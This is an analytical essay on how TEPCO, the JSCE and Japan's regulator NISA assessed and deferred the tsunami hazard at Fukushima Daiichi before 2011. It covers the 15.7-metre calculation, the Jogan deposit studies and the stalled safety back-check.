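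Synolakis and Kânoğlu similarly object that engineering standards specify a safety factor of 1.5 for ground motion, but flood heights had no such factor even though they are much more uncertain. Applying that factor to the 6.1-metre design height would have given about 9.2 metres, which is still below the 10-metre ground under Units 1 to 4 but far above the ground at the pumps.

JSCE has a different defence, which puts the responsibility on the utilities. After the accident, it said that its document does not directly produce a tsunami height for any particular plant, and that users have to choose the earthquake sources themselves from the latest knowledge at the time. The 2002 text partly supports this, since it gives the historical maximum as a lower limit and allows a larger magnitude. TEPCO could have added a source off Fukushima without breaking any of the method's rules. But the same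 text supplies the regions, the maximum magnitudes and the argument that the largest earthquakes have already happened, so a utility that used all of these as printed was following the method in the most obvious way.

### TEPCO's last study before the accident

On 26 November 2010, less than four months before the tsunami, TEPCO presented another assessment of Fukushima Daiichi at a symposium in Japan. Using the JSCE method, TEPCO had concluded that the highest water level to expect was 5.7 metres. It ended the presentation by saying that it had confirmed the safety of its plants.

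Synolakis and Kânoğlu think any experienced tsunami engineer would have questioned this study, and they give several reasons:

- TEPCO relied on a nearby earthquake of about magnitude 7.5. The two researchers argue that it should have been at least 8.2, on Ando's reasoning that the largest earthquake on record may not be the largest possible.
- That earthquake and one of magnitude 9.5 off Chile gave almost the same maximum height at the plant, which they find puzzling.
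- TEPCO appears not to have calculated how the water would behave once it reached the plant's ground. It treated the flood like water rising in a bathtub, when a long wave that meets a vertical wall can climb to more than twice its original height.
- The finest grid in the simulation had points 20 metres apart, too coarse for a harbour of about 535 by 685 metres with breakwaters. A simulation of a similar-sized harbour in Greece in the same year used 2 metres.
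- TEPCO did not compare its result with real events. Between 1992 and 2010, 20 tsunamis from earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 to 8.8 had reached maximum heights of 3 to 30 metres on land.
- The only distant source it considered was Chile, although waves from other parts of the Pacific rim could be up to three times as high off Fukushima as those from the 2010 Chilean earthquake.

These objections differ a lot in importance. The magnitude objection may be partly about scales, since JSCE's table gives 7.9 for the 1938 earthquake, and JSCE explains that magnitudes fitted to a tsunami are usually higher than those from seismic waves. Even so, 7.9 is well below 8.2. A finer grid would have changed the details of the flooding, but it seems very unlikely to have raised the calculated height from 5.7 metres to 13.

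The run-up objection is more serious. According to Acton and Hibbs, an IAEA team that visited Japan in 2011 also found that TEPCO's calculation had apparently not considered the plant's detailed layout. If the full doubling applied to TEPCO's 4.4-metre wave, the water would reach about 10 metres with the tide, the ground level of the reactor buildings. This estimate is probably too high, because a simulation of the shoreline already includes some of the reflection, but TEPCO could not know by how much without doing the calculation.

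Still, the choice of earthquake explains most of the error. The 15.7-metre result of 2008 shows that TEPCO's simulations could produce very high water when they assumed a large source near the trench. Improving the hydraulics of the 2010 study without changing its earthquake would only have made the estimate for that earthquake more precise.

### What "appropriately postulated" left open

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guideline on earthquake safety and mentioned tsunamis explicitly for the first time. In the translation that Acton and Hibbs use, a plant's safety functions must not suffer from "a tsunami which could be appropriately postulated to occur even if rarely" while it operates.

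The requirement allows no effect on the safety functions, but how strict it is depends on which tsunamis count, and the commission left that to judgment. "Even if rarely" has no number attached, so a reader could call both a once-in-530-years earthquake and a once-in-10,000-years one rare. "Appropriately" is even vaguer. It could mean that a tsunami counts if a government panel of seismologists considers it possible, or only if the profession has agreed on a wave source model for it.

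The second reading was much more convenient for the utilities, since the JSCE method was the accepted way to assess a tsunami and contained no such model off Fukushima. The commission asked for appropriate assumptions, the utilities looked to JSCE for them, and JSCE said that choosing the sources was up to the user, which returned the decision to the utilities. Each position is defensible, but together they meant that nobody had clearly taken on deciding whether a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima.

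### Putting a probability on a 10-metre wave

TEPCO says JSCE responded to the long-term evaluation by deciding to handle the forecast with a probabilistic method, because no massive earthquake was known along a large part of the trench off Fukushima. Work on the method was to start in 2003. The decision was sensible, because a probabilistic analysis can give a disputed source partial weight. The JSCE method of 2002 is deterministic, so it either includes a source at full strength or leaves it out.

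In 2006 Annaka, Satake and colleagues, in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, described how it works. Annaka worked for TEPCO's engineering subsidiary, and another of the group for TEPCO itself. The analyst lists every source that could send a tsunami to the site and estimates how often each one produces an earthquake. Simulations give the typical height of the resulting wave at the site, and the errors of past simulations show how far the real height might differ from it. The frequency of exceeding a height h is then a sum over the sources:

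frequency of exceeding h = Σ (earthquakes per year from the source) × (chance that one of them exceeds h at the site)

Suppose one source produces an earthquake every 100 years, with a 1 percent chance of a tsunami higher than 10 metres, and another produces one every 1,000 years, with a 20 percent chance. The expected frequency of tsunamis above 10 metres is then 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003 per year, or about once in 3,300 years. Repeating the sum for many heights gives a hazard curve, which shows how often a tsunami is expected to exceed each height.

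This accounts for the randomness of earthquakes, but experts also disagree about the facts, such as whether tsunami earthquakes can happen along the whole trench or only where they have happened before. The analyst draws these disagreements as a tree, in which each fork is a question and each branch a possible answer. Every path through the tree gives its own hazard curve. Annaka and colleagues surveyed tsunami and earthquake experts to decide how much weight to give each branch. They presented the average curve along with percentiles, such as the median and the 95th.

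The choice of curve can make a large difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts put 30 percent of the weight on a view that makes a 10-metre tsunami a once-in-5,000-years event, and 70 percent on a view that makes it a once-in-a-million-years event. The median is once in a million years, the same as if the minority view had been left out. Averaging the annual probabilities gives about once in 16,500 years, almost entirely because of the minority view.

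TEPCO's 2006 trial for Fukushima Daiichi was an analysis of this kind. It estimated that a tsunami above 10 metres would occur once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 years. In *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, presented at an international nuclear engineering conference, staff of TEPCO and its engineering subsidiary wrote that such an analysis was worthwhile because a tsunami might exceed the design height.

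The long-term evaluation can be used to illustrate roughly how the trial could have given such a low frequency, though this does not reconstruct TEPCO's calculation. One tsunami earthquake every 530 years on the stretch off Fukushima is 0.0019 per year. Reducing that to once in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 per year, requires multiplying by about 0.5 percent. This factor is the weight given to the view that such an earthquake can happen there at all, times the chance that it would then send more than 10 metres of water to the plant.

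| Weight on "it can happen here" | Chance of exceeding 10 metres that gives once in 100,000 years |
| --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 53 percent |

For once in a million years, every number in the right-hand column is ten times smaller.

Every row requires an assumption that looks hard to defend. Experts who were evenly split would have had to believe that only about one such earthquake in a hundred would send a wave of more than 10 metres to the plant. If real heights scatter around the computed ones with JSCE's limiting κ of 1.45, that would require a typical tsunami earthquake off Fukushima to produce a wave of only a little over 4 metres at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the 15.7 metres calculated in 2008, even if that calculation represents a bad case. Alternatively, the experts would have had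 to be nearly certain that the stretch was safe, and 400 years without such an earthquake there were poor evidence for that.

A third possibility is that TEPCO used a much lower earthquake rate than the long-term evaluation, or quoted a figure close to the median. The abstract by Annaka and colleagues gives no weights, and TEPCO's statement omits the weights, the rates and which curve its range came from, so it is impossible to tell which assumption made the figure so low. Such a figure depends on its weights, and a reader who sees "once in 100,000 years" without them cannot tell whether it is a well-supported conclusion or the result of a few confident answers to a questionnaire.

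TEPCO says it was cautious about the result because the trial was meant to test and improve a method still in development. That is a fair description of a first attempt, and this one figure does not justify accusing TEPCO of ignoring 10-metre waves. But a figure too unreliable to use was no reason for reassurance either, and TEPCO had no better estimate showing that the danger was negligible.

Because the disputed forecast was sent to the probabilistic study, the design height still depended on the JSCE method of 2002, which placed no tsunami source in the trench off Fukushima. Even a finished probabilistic analysis would have had no clear use, because the 2006 guideline gave no frequency to compare it with. *Development of Probabilistic Methodology for Evaluating Tsunami Risk on Nuclear Power Plants* (Sugino, Iwabuchi and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that researchers at the regulator's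 technical support organisation were still working on in 2008. JSCE published its report on the probabilistic method in 2011, nine years after the forecast.

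## What did TEPCO do with its own 15.7-metre calculation?

TEPCO could leave the long-term evaluation to JSCE's probabilistic study until September 2006, when NISA ordered the utilities to check their existing plants against the new guideline on earthquake safety. TEPCO's final report for this review, which the industry called the back-check, had to cover tsunamis at Fukushima Daiichi, so the company had to decide whether it should "appropriately" postulate a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

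The review went slowly. In July 2007 an earthquake shook TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the Sea of Japan coast, harder than its designers had assumed, and the government told the utilities to include the lessons in their checks. TEPCO's interim report of March 2008 dealt with ground shaking and left tsunamis for the final report. In December 2010 the company planned to submit it between fiscal 2011 and about fiscal 2015.

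Much of the evidence about the decisions in between comes from TEPCO's own final accident report, published in June 2012. The company questioned the employees involved after the disaster, when it had strong reasons to defend them, so its account of dates and tsunami heights deserves more trust than its account of what people believed.

### An 1896 earthquake, moved south

The engineers in TEPCO's Civil Engineering Survey Group, which was responsible for tsunamis, feared that reviewers would hold up the back-check if the company had no answer to the forecast, so they consulted tsunami experts. One replied that the Central Disaster Prevention Council, which draws up Japan's national disaster plans, had reached no conclusion about the trench off Fukushima. But this expert could not rule out a powerful earthquake there and thought TEPCO should include one. Another said it was difficult to decide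 whether to include it.

In April and May 2008, TEPCO calculated what such an earthquake would do. The forecast gave a place and a magnitude but no wave source model, so the engineers used the one for the 1896 Sanriku earthquake because it would be the most severe for the plant. *A short history of tsunami research and countermeasures in Japan* (Shuto and Fujima, 2009) reports that the 1896 tsunami reached a run-up of 38 metres. The engineers moved the fault south along the trench until it lay off Fukushima.

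In the simulation, the water rose to between 8.4 and 10.2 metres in front of the seawater intakes and to a maximum of 15.7 metres on the south side of the ground where Units 1 to 4 stand. That ground is at 10 metres, so the water there would have been 5.7 metres deep. The closest equivalent to the 13-metre wave of 2011 is the 10.2 metres at the intakes.

TEPCO also calculated the tsunami that an earthquake like the 1677 Boso earthquake would cause in the same place. The newspaper reporter Sasaki, in *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*, gives the result as 13.6 metres.

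### Two meetings in the summer of 2008

On 10 June 2008 the engineers presented the calculation to Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, and Masao Yoshida, who headed the engineers' department. (Yoshida was running Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami came.) Muto and the others asked for more detail on the hazard and on ways to lower the run-up.

The engineers returned on 31 July with an example of a defence, an offshore breakwater. They had not checked whether it could be built there. They roughly estimated that it would cost several tens of billions of yen and take about four years from the decision to completion. Even if no wave could get over the breakwater, it would lower the water at the seawater pumps by only 1 or 2 metres. A longer one would greatly reduce the flow towards the reactor buildings, and a seawall several metres high on the 10-metre ground could then hold back the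 rest.

Someone asked where a wave reflected by the breakwater would go. The engineers said it might grow larger as it headed for the neighbouring communities, and those at the meeting agreed that protecting the plant by increasing the danger to those communities would be undesirable. This was a serious objection to a breakwater, but it did not apply to measures inside the plant, such as sealing doors.

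Muto and Yoshida decided to ask JSCE's experts how to treat tsunami earthquakes in the trench, and to respond once JSCE had set clear rules. Until then, TEPCO would keep using JSCE's 2002 method, which included no tsunami source there. They judged the plant safe because they considered that method conservative, and because nobody could calculate the forecast's effect without a specific wave source model. They reported the decision to Ichiro Takekuro, the chief nuclear officer.

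In the autumn, TEPCO's staff asked experts about this plan and, by the company's account, met no strong opposition. But one expert, a member of the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, said that TEPCO should either take countermeasures or have "positive evidence" for ignoring the forecast. The expert suggested looking for tsunami deposits along the Fukushima coast to show that no such tsunami had happened there.

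Under this advice, anyone who wanted to leave the earthquake out had to justify it. TEPCO instead required the forecast to be justified first, and decided to keep the design height unchanged until JSCE produced a model.

TEPCO explained the question to JSCE's tsunami committee in February 2009 and made its formal request in June 2009, almost a year after the July meeting. The company described JSCE as a third party, but the research the committee then discussed was the utilities' own.

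### The Jogan calculation

The 15.7-metre figure came from the 1896 source, though some early accounts of the accident attribute it to the Jogan earthquake of 869. TEPCO calculated the Jogan tsunami separately. In October 2008, Satake gave the company an unpublished paper with two possible wave source models for 869, which he and his colleagues had fitted to sand deposits around Sendai and Ishinomaki. TEPCO ran both models in December. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011) gives the result for Fukushima Daiichi as 8.6 to 8.9 metres. The company later treated high tide differently and got 8.7 to 9.2 metres.

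| Earthquake in the simulation | When TEPCO ran it | Water at Fukushima Daiichi (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1896 source, moved off Fukushima | April–May 2008 | 8.4–10.2 at the intakes, 15.7 on the site |
| 1677 source, moved off Fukushima | 2008 | 13.6 |
| Jogan, two models | December 2008 | 8.6–8.9, later 8.7–9.2 |
| 1938 source off Fukushima, JSCE method | February 2009 | up to 6.1 |

Only the figure in the last row affected the design. TEPCO raised the seawater pump motors to cope with a 6.1-metre tsunami, two months after it had calculated a height of almost 9 metres from the Jogan models.

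The two calculations rested on different evidence, so an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other. The forecast implied very high water at the plant, but nobody had found traces of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The Jogan models gave lower water levels, but they described a tsunami that had certainly happened and had left sand a few kilometres from the plant.

The Jogan result also looked less alarming than it was, because 9.2 metres is below the ground under the reactor buildings, but it is 5 metres above the ground at the seawater pumps. Even at the buildings the margin was small. A 9 percent increase would have brought the water up to ground level there, at 10 metres, and Satake's estimate was a minimum, to which the JSCE method would normally have added variations of the fault.

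### Looking for sand at five places

Satake's paper said that the Jogan model needed checking against deposits along the Fukushima coast. Yoshida commissioned a survey, which ran from November 2009 to March 2010, when the rice fields were empty. *Tsunami deposit investigation in the Fukushima coastal area*, by Oikawa, Takao and colleagues, describes how the team drilled cores at five sites and dated the layers.

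- At south Matsukawaura they found two tsunami layers. Carbon dating showed that the lower one came from the Jogan tsunami, and they put its run-up at about 0.5 metres above sea level.
- At Urajiri they found four. The Jogan tsunami had reached 4 metres or less. One layer was younger, from about 1500, another dated from between 970 and 1160, and the oldest from between 730 BC and AD 420.
- At Hotokehama, Shimo-Asamigawa and Takaku they found none.

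TEPCO reported sand from the Jogan tsunami at heights of up to about 4 metres in northern Fukushima and none in the south, from Tomioka to Iwaki. It concluded that these findings did not fit the models behind its 9-metre result, and that more research was needed to determine the tsunami's source.

The result in the north shows little conflict, because sand gives only a minimum height for the flood. The 4 metres is also a height on land at Urajiri, while the 9 metres is at the plant's intakes. To compare them properly, an engineer would have to simulate the flood at Urajiri and check whether it reached the sand.

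Even so, TEPCO came close to assuming that past tsunamis had risen no higher than the sand they left. Sasaki reports that the company told a scientific conference in spring 2011 that these tsunamis had probably not exceeded 4 to 5 metres, because the traces went no higher. TEPCO planned to present, in the autumn, a source model that matched this height. The model would again have represented the smallest tsunami consistent with the sand rather than the worst case.

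The blank sites in the south are even weaker evidence, because rivers and farming disturb the few lowlands on that coast. Suppose, for illustration, that a site flooded by the Jogan tsunami had a 50 percent chance of showing its sand. Three flooded sites would then all be blank about 12 percent of the time, or 34 percent of the time if each had only a 30 percent chance of showing the sand. Conditions are probably similar along that coast, so the sites are not independent and the true chance of three blanks is higher. Three blank cores should therefore lower the probability of a tsunami in the south, but not by enough to rule one out.

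The plant's site could not have provided evidence of a 15-metre wave, because the wave would have hit the original bluff and left no deposits on top.

TEPCO's summaries of the survey also leave out some worrying evidence. The survey found four tsunami layers at Urajiri from a period of at most about 2,700 years, an average of at least one every 700 years or so. The layers do not show which earthquakes caused the tsunamis, some of which may have started far from Fukushima. But they do show that this coast had a track record of tsunamis large enough to leave sand, which nobody would have guessed from the 400 years of written records behind the design.

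### The last week

In 2009 TEPCO told NISA about the Jogan results and its plans for the survey. By its own account, TEPCO did not give NISA the calculation based on the 2002 forecast until 7 March 2011, almost three years after making it.

The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, part of the science ministry, was about to publish a new edition of its forecast that would describe the Jogan tsunami of 869. On 3 March the ministry discussed the text with several utilities. TEPCO wanted to prevent any misunderstanding about how much researchers knew, and pointed out that they had not settled the position or size of the earthquake that caused the tsunami, or whether such earthquakes had recurred in the same place.

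NISA asked to hear about this meeting and about TEPCO's tsunami work. On 7 March, four days before the earthquake, TEPCO's staff gave NISA both sets of results. Sasaki writes that the company's documents described countermeasures as still "under consideration" and gave October 2012 as the target for revising the official tsunami height. NISA's officials said they might issue an instruction later, but did not tell TEPCO to act at once.

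### The reasons TEPCO gave

In its April 2012 statement, TEPCO defended its handling of the 15.7-metre result by saying that no massive earthquake had ever happened in the trench off Fukushima, that the validity of the wave source model was in question, that other public bodies had not used the forecast in their own tsunami planning, and that JSCE was studying the matter.

On the forecast's own figures, the quiet record was weak evidence, but TEPCO also had a physical explanation for it. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) refers to a theory that the two plates are only weakly stuck together off Fukushima, so they would slide past each other before enough strain built up for a large earthquake. If this was right, Fukushima was different from Sanriku, and the forecast was wrong to treat the trench as uniform.

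This was TEPCO's best argument, but it was not strong enough to justify excluding the earthquake. TEPCO used the theory to explain the lack of recorded earthquakes, so that lack cannot also count as separate evidence for the theory. The magnitude 7.9 earthquake of 1938 shows that the deeper part of the boundary off Fukushima could store considerable strain. The government's committee had examined the structure near the trench and found it the same along the whole trench. The theory gave TEPCO a reason to put less weight on the forecast, but the expert who recommended including the earthquake evidently did not think it settled the question.

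A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that TEPCO had run the analysis voluntarily, assuming severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". That complaint is partly fair. The forecast did not specify a fault, and TEPCO's engineers moved the fault of the 1896 earthquake from elsewhere. That earthquake was also slightly too big, at magnitude 8.3 in JSCE's table compared with 8.2 in the forecast.

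But anyone could build a reasonable model from the information in the forecast. A magnitude of 8.2 corresponds to a seismic moment of about 2.5 × 10^21 newton-metres. If the fault is 200 kilometres long, like the 1896 rupture, and 50 kilometres wide, like both tsunami earthquakes in JSCE's table, then with the same stiffness as before, 4 × 10^10 pascals, the slip is about 6.3 metres. JSCE's model of the 1677 earthquake is almost identical, with the same length and width, a slip of 6.5 metres and a magnitude of 8.2. When TEPCO placed that model off Fukushima, it calculated that the water would reach 13.6 metres.

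The choice between the two sources therefore affected how high a wall would need to be, but not whether the reactor buildings would flood. Further study might have lowered the estimate, since the real fault could lie in a less harmful position. But the estimate would have had to fall a long way for the 10-metre ground to stay dry, and the pumps at 4 metres would have been under water under any plausible estimate.

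TEPCO's employees did more than doubt the model. After the accident, they said they had considered the height unrealistic, one "with no probability". The forecast put the chance of a tsunami earthquake on a given stretch of the trench at 6 percent in 30 years. The chance of one that caused a 15.7-metre tsunami at the site was certainly lower, but no evidence showed that it was zero.

TEPCO is right that other public bodies had not used the forecast. The Central Disaster Prevention Council's expert committee studied the Japan Trench for more than two years and in 2006 left out the stretch from Fukushima to Boso. TEPCO also calculated tsunami heights at the plant using the sources that Fukushima Prefecture adopted in 2007 and Ibaraki Prefecture in 2008 for their disaster plans. The results were about 5 metres and 4.7 metres, less than its own figure.

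These bodies did not provide independent support, however. The council planned only for earthquakes that had happened before and had recurred. Like the JSCE method, it therefore left out the trench off Fukushima, where no such earthquakes were on record. The council's plans also protect towns, where people can run uphill and planners have good reason to start with the most frequent disasters, whereas NISA's review required a nuclear plant to withstand tsunamis that come "even if rarely".

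The company's employees had a better complaint about the government, which they said expected utilities to develop wave sources on their own and then checked the results without giving any criteria. One government body had also published the forecast while another ignored it. Asking JSCE, a professional society, for a ruling was an understandable way to get an answer that reviewers would accept. Employees also worried that measures without outside backing might delay the review. That was a reason to want JSCE's approval, but it had no bearing on whether a tsunami could reach the buildings.

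### Waiting without protection

The remaining justification was that the hazard was being studied. A study can be the right response to a disputed hazard, as long as the plant is safe enough while the study is under way. When Muto and Yoshida asked JSCE to look into the earthquake source, they also had to choose what to assume in the meantime. They could have used the 15.7 metres until JSCE showed that it was too high. Instead they chose the existing method, which meant assuming that the earthquake would not happen. This had the same effect on the plant's defences as screening the earthquake out.

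TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline from August 2011, marks the work on the forecast and on Jogan as "under consideration" throughout. This description made the exclusion hard to challenge. By referring the question to a committee, TEPCO avoided having to either protect the plant or declare the earthquake not credible and give reasons that outside experts could attack.

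TEPCO's report describes no estimate of the risk of waiting, but one is possible. If the back-check had ended with fiscal 2015, the wait would have lasted almost eight years from the July 2008 meeting. An earthquake that comes once in 530 years has a 1.4 percent chance of happening in that time. An engineer who gave the forecast a 32 percent chance of being right, the result of the earlier calculation starting from even odds, would put the risk at a little under 0.5 percent. That is slightly more than the once-in-10,000-years benchmark allows over a plant's 40-year life. An engineer who gave the forecast only a 5 percent chance would put the risk below 0.1 percent, which makes the wait look tolerable. Both figures are somewhat too high, because not every such earthquake would have flooded the buildings.

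Even if TEPCO had started the breakwater in July 2008, the four-year project would have finished in July 2012, more than a year after the tsunami. But the breakwater was only one possible protection, and probably the slowest and most expensive. In 2002 the company had responded to a much smaller rise in the design height by raising pump motors 20 centimetres and sealing openings in buildings. Watertight doors for the rooms with the switchgear and batteries, or a spare generator and batteries on the higher ground behind the plant, would almost certainly have been cheaper and quicker.

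TEPCO also had reason to know how badly flooding would affect such rooms. In 2006 a study group that NISA had set up with its technical support organisation assumed that water would stay 1 metre above the ground around the main buildings. It found that seawater would enter through the openings and disable much of the electrical and motor-driven equipment. TEPCO objects that the group assumed a flood of unlimited duration and did not consider how likely one was. This is a reasonable objection to the 2006 study, but two years later TEPCO had a calculation showing how water could reach that level.

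Money does not fully explain TEPCO's inaction either. According to Sasaki, after the 2007 earthquake damaged Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO spent 100 billion yen strengthening the plant, which was more than its rough estimate for the breakwater. At Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, it had a simulation and a government forecast, and it waited for JSCE to turn them into a wave source model. In December 2011, nine months after the tsunami, TEPCO reported that JSCE still had no such model for the trench off Fukushima.

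## Why did the regulator not insist?

TEPCO could leave the tsunami question with JSCE for years because NISA never set a deadline for an answer. NISA had ordered the back-check and could have set one. TEPCO withheld the 15.7-metre result from NISA until March 2011, but NISA had enough other information to see a problem.

### What NISA knew by 2006

In March 2002 TEPCO sent NISA its new design height of 5.7 metres. TEPCO says the government confirmed the result. But the government's Investigation Committee, in *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* (2011), found that NISA gave no specific instructions or suggestions in response. According to Acton and Hibbs, NISA neither reviewed the analysis nor updated the licence, so the plant's permit still listed a design height of 3.1 metres when the tsunami came.

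A senior NISA official told Acton and Hibbs that the agency had neither "commissioned nor reviewed" simulations of how far a tsunami would run up the site. The agency's technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), does not seem to have used the JSCE method to check the utilities' results either. NISA therefore relied on TEPCO's figures for the water's height.

NISA knew more about what a flood would do. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, it and JNES set up the study group on flooded plants, and several utilities took part. A paper from August 2006 recorded that a 14-metre tsunami could send seawater into Fukushima Daiichi's turbine buildings and disable the power equipment, as NISA officials confirmed in The Japan Times' *NISA Tepco knew in 06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012).

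The group assumed water 1 metre above ground level, so the 14 metres probably refers to Unit 5 or 6, where the ground is at 13 metres. The same assumption gives 11 metres at Units 1 to 4.

The officials said NISA never checked whether the utilities had passed this finding on internally. Some people at TEPCO's headquarters evidently heard of it, because TEPCO says the group inspired a trainee there to choose tsunamis above the design height as a training topic.

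The experts who could have judged the likelihood of such a flood mostly worked elsewhere. A witness told the Investigation Committee that the official panels on reactor systems and on earthquakes generally worked separately. The systems experts saw no need to meet the earthquake experts because they assumed that no earthquake considered in the design could break vital equipment. The witness was describing safety reviews in general, but the same division would explain how NISA could know that a flood would black out the plant without asking its earthquake advisers whether such a flood was possible.

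### A review that kept getting longer

The back-check required a safety assessment of each plant against both shaking and tsunamis, so it could have brought the two questions together. But according to TEPCO's account of the review, the work on tsunamis came last and its date kept changing.

| Date | Step in the back-check |
| --- | --- |
| September 2006 | NISA orders the reassessment and asks for a plan |
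| 20 July 2007 | Four days after the earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the ministry tells utilities to revise their plans |
| December 2007 | NISA lists the lessons that other plants should apply |
| March 2008 | TEPCO submits an interim report on shaking for Fukushima Daiichi Unit 5 |
| September 2008 | NISA issues a further directive on the lessons |
| December 2008 | TEPCO revises its plan and gives no date for the final report |
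| June 2009 | TEPCO submits interim reports for the other five units |
| July 2009 | NISA accepts the interim report for Unit 5 |

The original plan had no interim report. TEPCO added it after the 2007 earthquake to show the public early that its plants were safe, and chose Unit 5 to represent Fukushima Daiichi. The interim report left tsunamis for the final report, so NISA could approve the work on shaking without anyone having to finish the work on tsunamis.

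NISA's own orders also delayed the work on tsunamis, because each new directive on shaking required more surveys and analysis. TEPCO says there were too few qualified engineers because all the utilities had started at once. It also says it was too busy with the 2007 lessons and the interim reports to set a date for the final report. The shortage was probably real. But TEPCO had calculated tsunami heights from the government's forecast and from the Jogan models by the end of 2008, so a lack of engineers can't explain why the answer had to wait until as late as 2015.

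The reactors kept running all this time, so a utility lost nothing by taking longer to finish its final report. The delay also put off any construction the report might require.

### "I find it unacceptable"

Outside experts reviewed the interim reports for NISA. Three subcommittees examined the plants and reported to a joint group, according to Okamura's *Change of giant tsunami study and the risk evaluation of the NPP* (2014). The seven members assigned to Fukushima Daiichi met 22 times between April 2008 and June 2009, but none was a tsunami expert, according to a press report excerpted in Hot Air's *Japanese agency dismissed member's worry about tsunami risk to nuke plant* (2011).

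Okamura belonged to the joint group, and his institute, AIST, had studied the Jogan deposits. At a meeting in June 2009, he asked why TEPCO's report did not mention the Jogan earthquake. "I find it unacceptable," he said, as translated in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012). TEPCO's representative answered that the company had used a more recent earthquake, of magnitude 7.9. JSCE gave the same magnitude for the 1938 earthquake used to set the plant's design height.

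According to TEPCO, NISA answered that the group was there to examine the interim report on shaking, and that tsunamis belonged in the final report. This was procedurally correct, but NISA had no date for the final report, so it was deferring Okamura's question to a document that might not appear for years.

In July 2009 NISA accepted the interim report for Unit 5 and added a passage about the Jogan earthquake. The agency noted that research institutions were still studying the deposits and the source of the tsunami, and said that operators should take "appropriate action as suitable" based on the results.

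This instruction did not say which results would count, who would decide that they were available, or how soon TEPCO would then have to act. When AIST reported its results to the government in spring 2010, a strict regulator could have decided that TEPCO had to act. But TEPCO had just finished its own survey of the sand and wanted more research, and NISA's wording let it justify waiting for that too.

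Okamura says the review went on to evaluate the smallest model of the Jogan earthquake, but that there was no further discussion of the earthquake's size or tsunami before March 2011.

NISA did follow up outside the meetings. TEPCO says it explained its work on the Jogan tsunami to NISA's examiners in August 2009. In September, at NISA's request, TEPCO gave the examiners and the head of the safety review section the tsunami heights it had calculated, which were up to 8.9 metres for Fukushima Daiichi.

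If this account is right, it is the strongest evidence against NISA. Its staff had a tsunami estimate almost 3 metres above the design height, from a source model that its adviser's institute had worked on. NISA could have doubted the model and still asked what would happen to the pumps if it was right. Nothing in TEPCO's account or the Investigation Committee's findings indicates that it asked.

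### Ten more years for Unit 1

Unit 1 started operating in March 1971, and TEPCO needed NISA's approval to run it beyond 40 years. NISA granted a ten-year extension in February 2011, a few weeks before the tsunami.

The review behind this decision dealt with ageing. According to Acton and Hibbs, inspectors checked whether safety equipment and structures would wear out, and TEPCO had to monitor critical parts during the extra ten years. The extension did not depend on a new tsunami assessment. A senior Japanese executive told Acton and Hibbs that it would have been difficult to discover the plant's vulnerability to tsunamis this way. Other countries also focused on ageing, and IAEA reviewers had criticised some of them for neglecting other safety issues.

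NISA did not break its rules by leaving tsunamis out of its review of the ten-year extension, but running the plant for longer added tsunami risk as well as ageing risk. The government's forecast implied about a 2 percent chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima in those ten years, compared with 0.1 percent for a once-in-10,000-years event. Even if only some of those earthquakes would have flooded the reactor buildings, the difference was large enough to justify asking about tsunamis.

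Unit 1 would also have had to stop if the extension had not been approved in time, whereas a late back-check had no consequence. TEPCO and NISA finished the ageing review about a month before the deadline, while the tsunami review, which had started in 2006, showed no sign of ending.

### Forty minutes on 7 March 2011

Masaru Kobayashi, the head of NISA's earthquake safety section, called the meeting of 7 March after hearing about research on the Jogan tsunami. He told Kageyama, an Associated Press reporter, that the meeting was polite and perfunctory and lasted 30 or perhaps 40 minutes.

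TEPCO brought a three-page paper stamped "handle with care". One of its three diagrams showed the company's estimate by the JSCE method, and the other two showed the higher waves suggested by more recent research. TEPCO promised to review its tsunami defences at all its plants by mid-April and to present a new assessment of Fukushima by October. Kageyama, who obtained the paper through a public records request, writes that the studies in it suggested a tsunami of up to 10 metres, which matches the forecast calculation's figure for the intakes. TEPCO says it also explained the rest of that calculation.

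Kobayashi recalled telling TEPCO that "a speedy response was necessary, if these numbers are true". He also said he was seeing the estimates for the first time, but TEPCO said it gave the Jogan heights to the head of the review section in September 2009. Both accounts could be true if somebody else held the post then, or if Kobayashi meant the higher figures from the forecast. Otherwise one of them is wrong, or NISA had forgotten a number that should have worried it.

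A TEPCO spokeswoman later said that none of the findings were conclusive. The company's paper cited AIST's 2010 research for the claim that reassessing the tsunami risk in north-eastern Japan would take two or three more years. Yuichi Namegaya, who had done that research, told Kageyama that working out the extent of the risk needed more time but that the danger was already clear. TEPCO and NISA had treated the unfinished work on the size of the tsunami as a reason to postpone deciding whether to prepare for one.

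By the 7 March meeting, it was too late for any order to protect the plant from the tsunami four days later. The regulator missed its chance to act in the 20 months between Okamura's question and that meeting.

### Expertise, independence and a missing deadline

NISA had too few people who understood tsunamis. The Nuclear Safety Commission's panel for the 2006 guideline included several seismologists but no tsunami expert, because its organisers thought seismologists could also deal with tsunamis. The Investigation Committee concluded that NISA had done too little to build specialist knowledge since its creation in 2001, and had apparently not tried hard enough to obtain research by other government bodies. This lack of expertise would explain why NISA accepted TEPCO's numbers and did not use the 2002 forecast to challenge them.

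A lack of expertise doesn't explain what happened after June 2009, when an expert on the Jogan deposits told NISA in a meeting that something was missing. According to the campaign group Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima*, JNES's annual reports, public since 2008, also predicted that a 15-metre tsunami overtopping a 13-metre breakwater would knock out all power at a reactor of similar size to Units 2 and 3 and destroy the core. NISA may have been unable to judge whether 8.9 metres was the right height, but it needed no special expertise to ask TEPCO for a plan in case it was.

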